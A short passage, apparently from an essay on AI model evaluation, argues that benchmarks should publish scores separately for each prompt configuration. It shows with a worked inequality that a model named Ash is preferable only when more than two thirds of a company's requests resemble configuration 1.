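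A company that has already fixed its prompt should test models with that prompt on its own tasks, and a public average is a poor substitute. But the builder of a public benchmark does not know every user's conditions, and many users face a mixture of them. If a share w of a company's requests resembles configuration 1 and the rest resembles configuration 2, Ash is the better choice only when

84w + 71(1 − w) > 80w + 79(1 − w),

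which means that w must be greater than two thirds. With separate scores for each configuration, every user can do this calculation with their own mix.
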